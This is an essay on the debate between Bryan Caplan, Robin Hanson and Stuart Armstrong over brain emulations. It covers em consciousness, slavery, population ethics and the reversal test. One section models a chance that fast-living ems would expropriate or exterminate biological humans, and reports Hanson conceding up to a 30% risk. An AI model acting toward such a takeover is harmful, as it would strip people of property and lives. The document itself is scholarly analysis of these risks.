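Alexander feared that competition would gradually strip ems of whatever makes a mind valuable. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and close friend, thinks ems would lack it from the start, because he does not believe that a computer model of a brain would be conscious. In June 2016, after publishing a long critique of *The Age of Em*, Caplan (2016) asked Hanson to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is now, the Age of Em as Hanson describes it, and an Age of Em that ends in human extinction within a year.

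### What the ratings measure

Hanson answered reluctantly, saying that he had written the book as an expert on facts, not values, so his own values should not affect anyone's opinion of its quality. Because Caplan had asked about extinction, Hanson took the scale to measure the total value of the future over time. In place of the Earth today, he rated a future in which nobody ever builds ems or any other AI and humans continue until they die out naturally, and gave it a 2. He gave a 5 to a future that reaches the em stage, and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans go extinct a year later.

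These ratings are weak evidence of how pleasant an em's life would be. The scale covers all of the future, and Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so most of the 5 probably reflects what comes afterward. He said he gave the higher rating because a civilization that gets as far as ems has a decent chance of continuing further, so someone could agree with him and still think that ems have mediocre lives.

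Caplan (2016) replied that Hanson was treating human extinction as a minor cost of progress. Caplan was not worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought it would be the worst event in history if they did, and that even infinitely many ems could not make up for it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson commented that nobody could call him indifferent, since he thinks the total value of the future is huge, which makes a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 a huge harm.

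Suppose the three points between 2 and 5 in Hanson's ratings represent 300 trillion good lives. Then 0.1 represents 10 trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today, so Caplan was wrong to read the small number as a sign that Hanson hardly cared about the loss of every biological human. But that loss would still cancel only a thirtieth of what Hanson thinks we gain by reaching the em stage. If the only choices were a future without AI and an em world in which humans soon died out, he would rate the second higher, at 4.9 to 2. Caplan objects to that comparison, and Hanson did not answer him by pointing out how much value 0.1 represents. But Hanson was only ranking outcomes, and did not say that anyone may kill humans to bring about the better one.

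### Whether ems would feel anything

If ems feel nothing, Caplan's claim about infinite numbers is easy to defend, since any number of such lives adds up to no wellbeing. Hanson replied that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who hold a "bizarrely numerological moral theory", in which a creature must contain many atoms with exactly eight protons to be conscious or have moral value. Those atoms are oxygen, which makes up most of a human body's weight.

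That is a good reply to anyone who accepts that ems feel joy and pain but gives them no weight because they run on silicon. In an earlier post that month, however, Caplan (2016) wrote that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans "makes sense if ems are literally conscious", but he denies that they would be. If only living brains can have experiences, the material of a mind matters because experience depends on it, and caring about it is not numerology. Some philosophers defend a preference for humans on other grounds, but Caplan relies mostly on this one.

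Caplan and Hanson had argued about consciousness since at least 2009, when they disagreed about whether Hanson could survive death by freezing his brain and later uploading it. In *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson argued that a person is made of the signals that brain cells send each other. Our bodies constantly replace their atoms without our noticing. Hanson argued that we also wouldn't notice if our brain cells were replaced by very different parts that sent each other the same signals, so he saw no reason to call the old parts real and the new ones a simulation.

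Caplan replied that no physics textbook contains even an attempt to connect firing neurons with the pain he feels or his love for his children, and that nobody can see pain through a microscope. He thought that if neuroscience shows anything about feelings, it shows that they require a biological brain. In his view, expecting a computer program to feel made as little sense as expecting it to put out a fire, which a real brain could do if poured over the flames.

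Caplan and Hanson disagree about whether consciousness survives simulation. Caplan thinks it is like wetness, which a simulated storm does not produce, while Hanson thinks it is like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs. In a passage that Caplan (2012) quotes, Hanson says that the mind is literally a system for processing signals, and that engineers know how to reproduce such systems in very different devices. Caplan answered that Hanson uses the term so broadly that even a rock processes signals, for example by warming up in the sun, so the description does not distinguish minds from other things. A narrower definition would avoid that problem, but Hanson would still have to show that feeling depends only on the signals.

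One reader of Caplan's 2009 post asked him to imagine replacing a man's neurons one at a time with artificial ones, and to say when the man's feelings would stop. Another reader answered that if you used bits of plastic instead, no single replacement would make a noticeable difference, yet the man would end up dead. But the plastic would gradually ruin his speech and memory, while good artificial neurons would preserve both. If his feelings faded anyway, he would go on describing them exactly as before, which would be strange, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

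An em's own testimony cannot settle whether it is conscious, since an accurate emulation of Caplan would insist that it loved its children whether or not it felt anything. Neuroscientists who work on emulation mostly leave the question to others, and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude it from their report. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median expert thought it 90% likely that a computer could in principle have subjective experiences, and the group considered brain simulations the most likely computer systems to have them. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. According to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, an interview about the survey, only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle.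 Caplan also has some expert support. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation.

### How the total depends on the answer

A total utilitarian who is unsure whether ems are conscious can multiply the ems' total wellbeing by the probability that they are, since ems that are not conscious add nothing. In the earlier example of total utilitarianism, ten billion humans have a total wellbeing of 800 billion and ten trillion ems have a total of 10 trillion.

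| Probability that ems are conscious | Expected total for the ems | Compared with the humans' 800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 12.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 5 trillion | 6.25 times as much |
| 0.01 | 100 billion | one eighth as much |
| 0 | 0 | nothing |

On these numbers, ems would make up for the loss of the humans if the probability that ems are conscious is above 0.08. But a probability of 0.5 means an even chance that nobody is left who can enjoy anything, and someone might refuse that gamble even if the average result looks good. The gamble arises only if the humans die. If they live alongside contented ems, the ems either add wellbeing or add nothing. Doubt about whether ems are conscious is therefore a much stronger reason to keep humans alive than to avoid creating ems.

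To maintain that even infinitely many ems could not make up for human extinction, Caplan must either be completely certain that ems feel nothing or reject this way of adding up wellbeing. A low probability that they feel anything is not enough to support his claim, because a thousand times as many ems would make up for the humans at any probability above 0.00008, and infinitely many would do so at any probability above zero. Many people would reject this way of adding up wellbeing because it allows a tiny chance of an enormous population to outweigh everything else.

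Caplan also complains that the book's wording assumes Hanson's own answer. Near the beginning, Hanson tells readers to quit if they see no point in imagining the lives of their "descendants", by which he means ems. Caplan says almost everyone else takes the word to mean biological humans. He adds that an author who was really neutral about consciousness would have devoted about half the book to biological humans, while Hanson devotes about 2%.

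In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the book would be unreadable if he replaced "people" each time with a phrase about machines that act like humans. He also says that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found that claim bizarre, since biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight in Hanson's forecast. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to their religions.

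Hanson's reply is good enough for a forecast, because an em lawyer who feels nothing can still draft contracts and drive down the wages of human lawyers. But when Hanson evaluates the em world, he counts creatures who find their lives worth living, and an em that feels nothing can't do that. So he needs an argument that ems are conscious, and calling them descendants does not show that they are.

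### Pain, slavery and docile workers

Caplan thinks that if ems are conscious, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". In the book, Hanson argues that employers would seldom motivate ems with pain, because they hardly ever use it on skilled workers today. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit if employers tried this. He thinks terror works even for complex tasks when workers cannot leave, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and soon produced a bomb.

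Past slave owners often combined punishments with rewards, which Caplan says was because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone producing less than the top tenth would have to kill nine workers in ten. In a July post, Caplan (2016) argues that the owner of an em would not face this problem. The owner could run a few dozen copies, make their lives depend on the results, and then punish any later copy that achieved less. Caplan also does not expect sympathy to restrain owners. In another post, Caplan (2016) predicts that people would treat ems worse than animals and more like characters in a videogame.

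In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson accepts that some ems might be slaves but argues that most would not be. Owners of galley and plantation slaves controlled nearly everything their slaves did and used pain to enforce that control. Slaves in complex jobs usually had more freedom over the details of their work, and some kept part of what they earned, because motivation matters more when a job requires attention or creativity. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and he thinks employers could get most of what they wanted by having ems pay off a debt while otherwise living as they chose.

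He also points out that slaves were usually a minority even in societies that had many of them, putting them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some statements in this quick review were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were slaves in 1860.

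The first ems would have some protection, because the first scans would destroy the brain. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, reasons that either the people scanned first expect decent treatment afterward, or somebody has to kill them against their will. He expects volunteers with high incomes, in a world that forbids slavery. But he admits that attitudes could change, and that if slavery became legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job suited to slaves, whatever the first volunteers had expected.

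Ems' speed might also protect them. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, noted that a human owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for about three years of their time. The owner could appoint em supervisors, but McCluskey thought they would sympathize with their workers, much as human managers do. This makes it less likely that biological humans could run the em economy by terror, though it would not stop an em from terrorizing other ems.

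Caplan is right that we cannot learn from studies of free workers how people perform when they cannot quit. But one Soviet project is weak evidence that terror would usually work better than the alternatives, especially since the physicists may also have worked hard out of patriotism or interest in the problem. Hanson's evidence is stronger for most skilled jobs.

Caplan also expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. This describes a personality and implies nothing about consciousness, since docile people feel pain as much as anyone else. He estimated that if owners chose such people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. After checking five randomly chosen pages at Hanson's request, Caplan lowered his estimate to 80% in *Hanson's Predictions*.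 In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same verdicts and counted 63% wrong by Caplan's standards, or 31% without the assumption that ems are robot-like. Hanson says in *My Questions For Bryan* that most of the book does not depend on that assumption. For instance, copying would push wages down however docile the copies were.

Hanson also doubts the assumption itself. The most productive people he knows are nothing like Caplan's description, and he asked Caplan to name any workers who were. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would make docility such a high priority only if slaves rebelled often and did great damage, in which case free workers would have a large advantage. Extremely docile slaves would not rebel, but they would lack initiative and creativity, so free workers would outperform them too.

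Caplan's objection about pain weakens as the ems become more docile. He himself says that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. A total utilitarian might not object to trillions of conscious ems who enjoyed serving, although for Alexander they would still lack most of what he values in a mind.

### Would biological humans be safe?

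Hanson hopes that ems would leave retired humans alone because both groups would rely on the same courts, banks and property laws. Caplan replies that even a small risk becomes large when ems live so fast. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating the humans, which means seizing everything they own. At a thousand times human speed, ems live through a thousand years in one calendar year. If a generation lasts ten of those years, a human year contains 100 generations, and humans keep their property only if all 100 leave them alone. The chance that at least one does not is

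1 − 0.995^100 = 1 − 0.606 = 0.394

or about 40%. Over two years it would be 63%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a generation lasts thirty years, there are only 33 in a human year and the risk is about 15%. With 100 generations and a risk of 0.1% each, it is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that every generation is equally dangerous, regardless of earlier ones. If the danger depended mainly on how secure property law was when the era began, each peaceful generation would be evidence that the next would be peaceful, and the risk would add up more slowly. Caplan instead expects the danger to grow, because he thinks that within a few generations ems would have their own identity and social networks and would vastly outnumber rich humans who no longer contributed anything.

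Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book. He said he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era even if they survived it. He did not dispute the calculation, and Caplan asked him whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

Their estimates were fairly close by October, when they debated at the Soho Forum whether robots would eventually dominate the world. Afterward, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%. Even a risk near that limit is a serious concession, because biological humans would gain from the em economy only if they lived to collect the returns on their investments, and most people would refuse a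 fortune that came with a 30% risk of death within the year.

On Hanson's scale, however, the risk hardly matters. If his rating of 5 assumes that humans survive the first year, a 30% chance of it falling to 4.9 reduces the expected rating only to 4.97.

### Two reasons to hope for ems

Caplan nevertheless ended his critique by saying he hopes the Age of Em comes, though he thinks it "astronomically unlikely". His fears for humanity apply to ems with ordinary human personalities, and he expects owners to choose docile ones, who would not rebel. Humans would then own all the ems and their output. Since he thinks ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, he calls this "a great outcome" even if their owners treat them brutally.

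Hanson prefers a future with ems because he thinks civilization would be more likely to last, and because so many ems might find their lives worth living. He and Caplan would disagree about which em worlds to welcome. If ems flourished after humans had died out, Hanson would rate that future at 4.9, while Caplan would call the extinction the worst event in history. If humans lived in luxury while trillions of ems worked in fear of torture, Caplan would be pleased, but the world could be a disaster by Hanson's standard because the ems might not find their lives worth living.

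Caplan and Hanson could each be badly mistaken if they are wrong about consciousness. Suppose ten trillion frightened ems each have a wellbeing of −1 if they are conscious. For a total utilitarian, even an 8% chance that they are conscious would cancel the 800 billion units of wellbeing that ten billion happy humans enjoy, so Caplan needs to be very confident that ems are not conscious before he calls that world great. If ems feel nothing, the future that Hanson rates at 4.9 would have no one to benefit once the humans were gone, unless some later kind of mind were conscious.

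## The exchange with Stuart Armstrong: whether critics only want people like themselves

If Caplan is wrong and ems are conscious, their opinion of their lives seems to matter a great deal, and Hanson expects most of them to be glad they exist. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought we would learn little from their opinion. He warned on the discussion forum LessWrong on July 2, 2012, that Hanson's scenario could lead to the mass death of "unhappy life-loving uploads". In the comments, Hanson accused Armstrong of wanting the future to belong to people like himself. Hanson also said, more plainly than almost anywhere else, that he would welcome an em world.

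### Wanting to live and living well

Armstrong starts from Hanson's own account of selection, in which minds willing to live on subsistence wages make the most copies. Because selection depends on what a mind chooses rather than how it feels, a miserable em that still wants to live and does the same work as a happy one multiplies just as fast. After enough copying, nearly every em would sincerely want to live, whether or not its life was good.

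Some humans already want to live without being sure that their lives are good. A translator who joined the discussion could not say whether 56 years of life had contained more good than bad. If asked to approve the creation of a second person who would live the same life, the translator would have wondered why anyone wanted to do that. But the translator had a husband and a cat, was looking forward to a holiday, expected dying to be nasty, and was not ready for suicide. Another participant knew several people who did not consider their lives worth living but stayed alive to improve the world.

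An original's consent to being copied is not much better evidence. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion pointed out that egoists who do not identify with their copies might agree to copying with almost no assurance about how the copies will be treated. Hanson's lawyer, who copies herself only if she expects the copy to find life worth living, would then be competing with people who copy themselves without considering that question.

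These invented numbers illustrate the effect of falling wages. Of a thousand candidates for copying, 600 would have good lives at a wage of $10 a year, but only 100 would at $1. At either wage, 95% of those with good lives want to go on living, and so do 30% of those with bad lives. Employers copy only the ones who want to live.

| | Wage of $10 | Wage of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who would have good lives | 600 | 100 |
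| Those among them who want to live | 570 | 95 |
| Candidates who would have bad lives | 400 | 900 |
| Those among them who want to live | 120 | 270 |
| Good lives as a share of all who want to live | 83% | 26% |

At both wages, every em that employers copy wants to live. A visitor who asked them would get the same answer whether most lives were good or bad.

The result depends mainly on how many people with bad lives want to continue them. If only 1% did, good lives would make up 99% of the copies at $10 and 91% at $1, and the ems' wish to live would be strong evidence after all. The translator's uncertainty suggests the figure is above 1%, but nobody knows what it is.

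Selection of this kind also does not favor misery. If a small mood adjustment would make an em happier without reducing its output, its employer has no reason to refuse, and faster testing should make such adjustments easier to find. Ems may also mind a shortage of computing power less than humans mind a shortage of food, since humans did not evolve to dread a lack of computing power. Armstrong's argument is therefore a reason to discount what ems say about their lives, but it does not show that those lives would be bad.

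### Death on a subsistence wage

Armstrong also objected to how often ems would die. An em that earns only enough to keep running has no savings, so a job that pays slightly less than expected can leave it unable to pay for its hardware. If one job in ten falls short, only about 12% of ems survive twenty jobs. Copies of the survivors replace the dead and keep the population the same size, so everyone in it remembers only success.

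Insurance could prevent many of these deaths. If members earn enough on average to cover their costs, a clan can use one member's surplus to cover another's shortfall, and Hanson expects clan members to trust each other enough to do this. This does not help when the whole clan is short of money at once, for instance because a cheaper clan has learned its trade. A recession could therefore affect ems the way a bad harvest affected poor farmers.

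Armstrong has argued on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that waste can be a useful reserve. He called the loss of more than half the world's food a "moral tragedy", but thought the surplus might one day save humanity, because companies that compete on efficiency try to eliminate every other kind of slack. Competition among ems would eliminate slack far more thoroughly. Still, instead of erasing an em that ran out of money, somebody could store it cheaply and restart it when business improved. The number of deaths would then depend on who paid for storage and whether anyone wanted the stored ems back.

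A total utilitarian would be indifferent if one em ended and a copy of another, equally happy em took its place. Many people would say that the first em has still lost something, since it wanted to live. How much it has lost seems to depend on how long ago it split from its surviving copies. A spur that ends after an hour loses only an hour of memories, while an em that split from its clan thirty subjective years ago may have a marriage and a career that no other copy remembers.

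Hanson replied to Armstrong that almost any competitive world contains a lot of "death" if we define the word broadly enough. He did not think this meant individuals would often feel terror, which depends more on psychology and on how they think about their own ending. In 1994 he had expected selection to favor uploads who treat a copy's end as lost memories rather than death. In a later talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says ems will take this view "because it helps them get along". IEET's *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'*, a favorable review of his book, recommends that people today adopt the same relaxed attitude to death.

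If Hanson is right about this, ems will suffer much less from fear than Armstrong's phrase "mass death" suggests, which matters to anyone who cares about suffering. But an attitude that spreads because it is useful may be common even if it is wrong. Ems could be mistaken about what they are losing, however calm they are, or about whether a miserable life is worth continuing.

### Whether Armstrong favors his own kind

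Hanson replied mainly by comparing ems to our ancestors, who were also poor and often died early. He inferred that if Armstrong thought such conditions made ems' lives not worth living, he must think the same about nearly all his ancestors and would prefer that they had never existed. Because Armstrong seemed to find his own life worth living, Hanson reasoned that he must see people like himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his existence justified all the suffering that led to it. Hanson concluded that Armstrong would most want to slow future change enough that "people very much like you continue to dominate".

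Armstrong answered both points. About his ancestors, he said he would prefer that their lives had been better, not that there had been more of them. Someone can wish that a medieval farmer had had more food and fewer dead children without wishing that the farmer had never been born.

Armstrong said he wanted the future to change in many directions, with more excitement, freedom and fun. He would "eagerly embrace" a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and was willing to extend the list to practically every characteristic he had. He would even accept a world without himself or any copy of him if it avoided the Malthusian one. He ruled out only changes toward worlds with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

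Armstrong gives a good answer to Hanson's charge that he only wants people like himself. If he disliked the em world because it contained few people like him, he should also dislike a world with no mathematicians or academics. He says he would welcome that world, so resemblance cannot explain his preference. His complaint would also apply to a Malthusian world made up entirely of Stuart Armstrongs.

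Hanson could reply that Armstrong still wants people who share his values. Armstrong gives up his sex, his profession and his race, but not his love of freedom and fun, and people who grow up in rich countries may value these more than most people in history did. That may be true, but then the charge applies to everyone, because nobody can judge a future without using some values. Hanson's own view that more lives worth living are better is also a value that many people do not share. It would be more useful to ask whether Armstrong has good reasons to care about choice and early death. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test is a more formal way to check for bias.

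Armstrong replies to Hanson's question about past lives without saying whether the typical one was worth living. If it was, an equally hard em life could be worth living too, and his real disagreement with Hanson is about whether more lives can make up for worse ones. If it was not, he has to accept that most of human history was bad for the people who lived through it.

Armstrong's argument about selection makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Evolution favored ancestors who struggled to stay alive, so by his reasoning their struggle is weak evidence that they lived well. Hanson's comparison with history does not refute Armstrong, but it shows that anyone who applies his argument to ems should also apply it to medieval farmers, and perhaps to themselves.

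One reply in the discussion was that a moral theory only needs to guide future choices, not judge lives that are already over. This avoids the question about medieval farmers, but the same question comes up about children who will be born into very poor families next year. Anyone whose theory counts against creating poor ems has to explain whether it also counts against those births, and why.

Armstrong's other writing suggests that he cares more about how good lives are than about how many there are. He jokes on the Practical Ethics blog that he is not the repugnant conclusion's greatest fan. He cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that, given a few technical assumptions, any theory of population ethics implies one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is the repugnant conclusion. The second is that making a fixed amount of happiness more unequal is sometimes an improvement.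 The third is the "sadistic conclusion", that adding a few bad lives is sometimes better than adding many lives barely worth living. Armstrong accepts the sadistic conclusion and says that doing so is trivial, but Huemer treats a similar ranking as a serious reason to reject critical levels.

### What Hanson said he would welcome

Armstrong did not dispute the value of Hanson's research, but thought Hanson sometimes presented it in ways that made the outcome seem more attractive. Hanson answered that his forecast could help people like Armstrong find policies to change the outcome. A participant then asked whether we should try to avoid the Malthusian future or bring it about. Hanson said it depended on the alternative. When pressed to compare it with life now, he called that an unrealistic choice, but wrote that if ems arrived as he imagined, there would be "trillions of ems with lives worth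 living" in addition to the billions of humans who would exist anyway with a similar quality of life, and that this "sounds good to me."

Hanson was endorsing an upload world, not proposing a plan to create one. He said people overestimate their influence on such large matters. In his view, nobody gets to choose between uploads, another kind of AI, and neither, though people might make an upload world arrive a little sooner or more smoothly.

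The comparison also assumes two things that his critics deny. The first is that ems' lives are worth living, which Armstrong had just questioned. If each of ten trillion ems has a wellbeing of 1 when its life is good and −1 when it is bad, the shares in the table above give a total of about 6.6 trillion at a wage of $10 and about −4.8 trillion at $1. Trillions of ems therefore make an em world much better only if most of their lives are good, and much worse if most are bad.

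The second assumption is that the humans would exist anyway and be no worse off. If so, ems are a pure addition, and even someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion might welcome them. Hanson's book describes a less comfortable outcome, with robots "sidelining ordinary humans" and humans no longer able to earn wages. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thought this language was misleading, since Hanson also expects humans to live very well. He said robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders, but this is true only for humans who own shares.

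Hanson later conceded to Caplan that there was a risk of humans being exterminated. This also changes the comparison, because the em world might then lose the humans who would otherwise exist, rather than only adding ems to them. A total utilitarian could still prefer that world, but someone who welcomed only the addition of ems would have to reconsider.

In 2009, Caplan wrote at Econlib that Hanson would deny being a doom-sayer because, as Caplan understood it, Hanson cares about total welfare, not welfare per head. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson wrote that universal abundance requires strong limits on population growth, so it means abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not exist yet. Armstrong could answer, as Hughes did, that such limits wrong no one.

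### When a preference is evidence of wellbeing

One participant suspected that Hanson's approval was "sour grapes", meaning that he had decided the em world was inevitable and then persuaded himself he wanted it. There is little evidence for this, and Hanson's arguments would be just as good or bad if it were true. But philosophers have used the sour grapes fable to ask when anyone's satisfaction shows that they are well off.

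In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this fable in 1983 to criticize theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Such theories imply that keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he does not want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's idea concerns only this process, in which a mind unconsciously gives up a desire in order to escape the pain of frustration, and does not depend on any standard of what is good for the fox.

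Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster argues that they are not autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so that their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Nussbaum concludes that satisfying preferences deformed in this way does not make a person's life better.

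Elster's charge has less force against ems than it first appears. His fox changed his mind about the grapes because he could not reach them, whereas selection can favor people who already prefer work. A surgeon who has always preferred work to vacations, and could have chosen either, did not form that preference because vacations were out of reach. Her copies inherit a preference she formed freely, and it is no less her own if employers make a billion copies of her. The charge would have more force if her copies came to dislike vacations only after learning that they would never have one.

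Sen and Nussbaum's objection applies however the preference arose, because they ask what a person is able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes living a life of normal length, playing, and having some control over one's surroundings, which are close to the things Armstrong wanted to protect. Spurs would do badly on all three unless we count the whole clan as one person, though ems would do well on health. But humans wrote the list, so Hanson can repeat his charge that critics judge ems by what suits people like themselves. Breakey notes that few philosophers reject adaptive preferences completely, and the Stoics thought it wise to want only what is within one's power.

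People who suffer a loss sometimes become as happy as before, and sometimes they only stop hoping for anything better. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* describes how writers have drawn opposite lessons from the first kind of adaptation. Some think it makes welfare policies futile, while others think it shows that subjective measures of wellbeing are inadequate. A total utilitarian who counts happiness should accept the recovered happiness as a real gain, even for an em that has adapted to constant work. An em that has merely stopped hoping is no happier than it was when it still hoped, and we can learn little from its willingness to continue.

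Ems would be better witnesses than the people Sen and Nussbaum have in mind, because every em would remember its original's life up to the scan, often a comfortable one. A scanned surgeon who spends a year as an em and says it is better than her old life has tried both. The earliest ems, including those who wanted to stop, would give the most useful testimony, because competition would not yet have removed the ones who disliked being ems. Hanson himself expected in 1994 that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would most of the early models that got the brain's emotional chemistry wrong. A survey of only the models that developers chose to keep would miss these cases.

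Researchers could also test ems in ways that are impossible with humans. They could offer to switch an em off for its next working day and restart it the following morning, with the same pay, friends and prospects. The em would not have to fear death, because it would lose only that day's experience. An em that wanted to live but chose to skip nearly every day would be close to what Armstrong had in mind. One that declined because it was looking forward to its work would be much better evidence for Hanson than one that simply did not want to die.

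## The reversal test: whether rejecting an emulation world is status quo bias

Armstrong answered Hanson by listing traits of his own that he would be happy to see disappear. Someone could write such a list sincerely and still favor the present for no good reason. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check for this bias that does not depend on what people believe about their own motives. They wrote about raising human intelligence and did not discuss ems, although they thank Hanson for his comments.

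Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is irrational, since the present may be better than the alternative.

### Evidence that people favor what they have

Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had much more reliable service than the others, and the researchers told each group which combination it currently had.

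| | Chose reliable, expensive service | Chose unreliable, cheap service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with unreliable service | 5.8% | 58.3% |

Everyone else chose one of the other four combinations. Most people in each group wanted what they already had, and hardly anyone wanted what the other group had. Some of this may have been sensible, since a household used to blackouts might already own a generator. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study is easy to explain in other ways. But in another experiment, people imagined inheriting money and chose how to invest it. An investment became much more popular when the researchers said that much of the money was already in it, even though switching would have cost almost nothing. People had no time to get used to the investment, since the inheritance was imaginary.

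Neither experiment was about ethics or the distant future. They make it reasonable to suspect that some unease about ems comes from a preference for the familiar, but they cannot show whose unease does.

### The reversal test and the double reversal test

Some people think that raising human intelligence would be bad overall, for instance because smarter people would get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good. Almost all would say no. They must then believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence, because very few possible levels can have that property.

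The reversal test applies this reasoning to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks that increasing it and decreasing it would both have bad overall consequences, she has to explain why no change to it could improve things. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing a trait may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord agree that we should probably not make everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height and the change would have no obvious benefit. Evolution might also have found the best value already, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Or the change might carry a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of disaster. Bostrom and Ord think none of these explanations works for intelligence.

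The double reversal test is for people who offer such explanations. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and cannot be removed. It will cause everyone mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would want the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than people were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would pour new poison into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise then, it would also be good to use the therapy today, when there is no poison, because the result would be the same.

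The test is for someone who thinks a quantity should neither rise nor fall. We ask her whether it would be good to counteract a natural force that was about to change it. If she says yes, we ask whether it would be good to undo that intervention when the force was about to vanish. If she says no, there is a strong case for the original intervention even if the force never appears. She has already weighed the burdens of changing, the risks and the interests of existing people in her second answer, so she cannot easily appeal to them again.

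### Income, numbers and biology

An em world would differ from ours in many ways, and someone may be biased about one difference but reasonable about another. It helps to consider separately how much each mind earns, how many minds there are, and what share of them are biological.

Critics easily pass the test on income. Hughes and Armstrong object that ems would be poor, but they would be delighted if people became richer than they are now, so they do not think present incomes are ideal. The same is true of leisure and length of life. Their objections to poverty, overwork and early death may be wrong for other reasons, but they do not come from a preference for the status quo.

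The number of minds is a harder case. Someone who would be sorry to see the population fall from eight billion to four billion, and just as sorry to see it rise to sixteen billion, should explain why. She might say that a smaller population would have fewer inventors and a larger one would run short of land. That is a reasonable answer for biological humans, but ems would need hardware and electricity instead of farmland, so she would still have to explain why adding ems would be bad.

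A critic could also say that ten trillion ems is too many. Bostrom and Ord warn that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. A critic who would welcome twenty billion people but reject ten trillion ems thinks only that the best number lies somewhere between the two, not that the present population is ideal.

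Since population and income trade off when resources are limited, we can also test them together. Would it be better to have half as many people, each twice as rich, if this happened through fewer births? Hughes could say yes, because in his view nobody has a duty to create more people. Someone who uses his argument against copying ems, but regrets falling birth rates because of the children who will never exist, would need to explain why the two cases differ.

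The reversal test does not challenge critics who want all minds to be biological. As far as anyone knows, every human-like mind on Earth is already biological, so the share of biological minds cannot rise. Bostrom and Ord's reasoning depends on it being unlikely that the present value just happens to be the best one, which does not apply to a value at the end of its range. In a town where every child can read, a teacher who opposes any fall in literacy is not biased just because she has no further rise to support. Clarke (2016), a philosopher, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and this seems to be a case where it gives no evidence either way about bias.

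We can make some more progress by applying the test to a related quantity that could rise or fall, the share of a typical human body that is artificial. Few people would remove pacemakers and artificial hips to make humanity more biological. If they also oppose replacing more body parts, they have to explain why the current amount is exactly right. Many would reply that they don't mind artificial parts and only fear that an artificial brain would feel nothing, which is Caplan's objection to ems. This objection may be mistaken, but it doesn't depend on the status quo, since it would be just as strong or weak if ems had existed for centuries.

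### If emulations were already here

The double reversal test can be adapted to ems, though Bostrom and Ord did not do so. Suppose a disease cuts the birth rate so much that the population will fall from eight billion to four billion. Governments create four billion ems with decent lives, so the total stays the same. A century later the disease disappears, and the number of biological humans starts to climb back to eight billion. Should the governments get rid of the ems to stop the total from rising to twelve billion?

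Anyone who thinks the ems are conscious will surely say no. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, that answer would give us a strong case for creating four billion ems today. But this version is weaker than the poisoned water example, because getting rid of the ems would kill four billion people who want to live, whereas never creating them would kill nobody. Hughes thinks only existing people have rights, so he can oppose both creating ems and destroying them without being biased.

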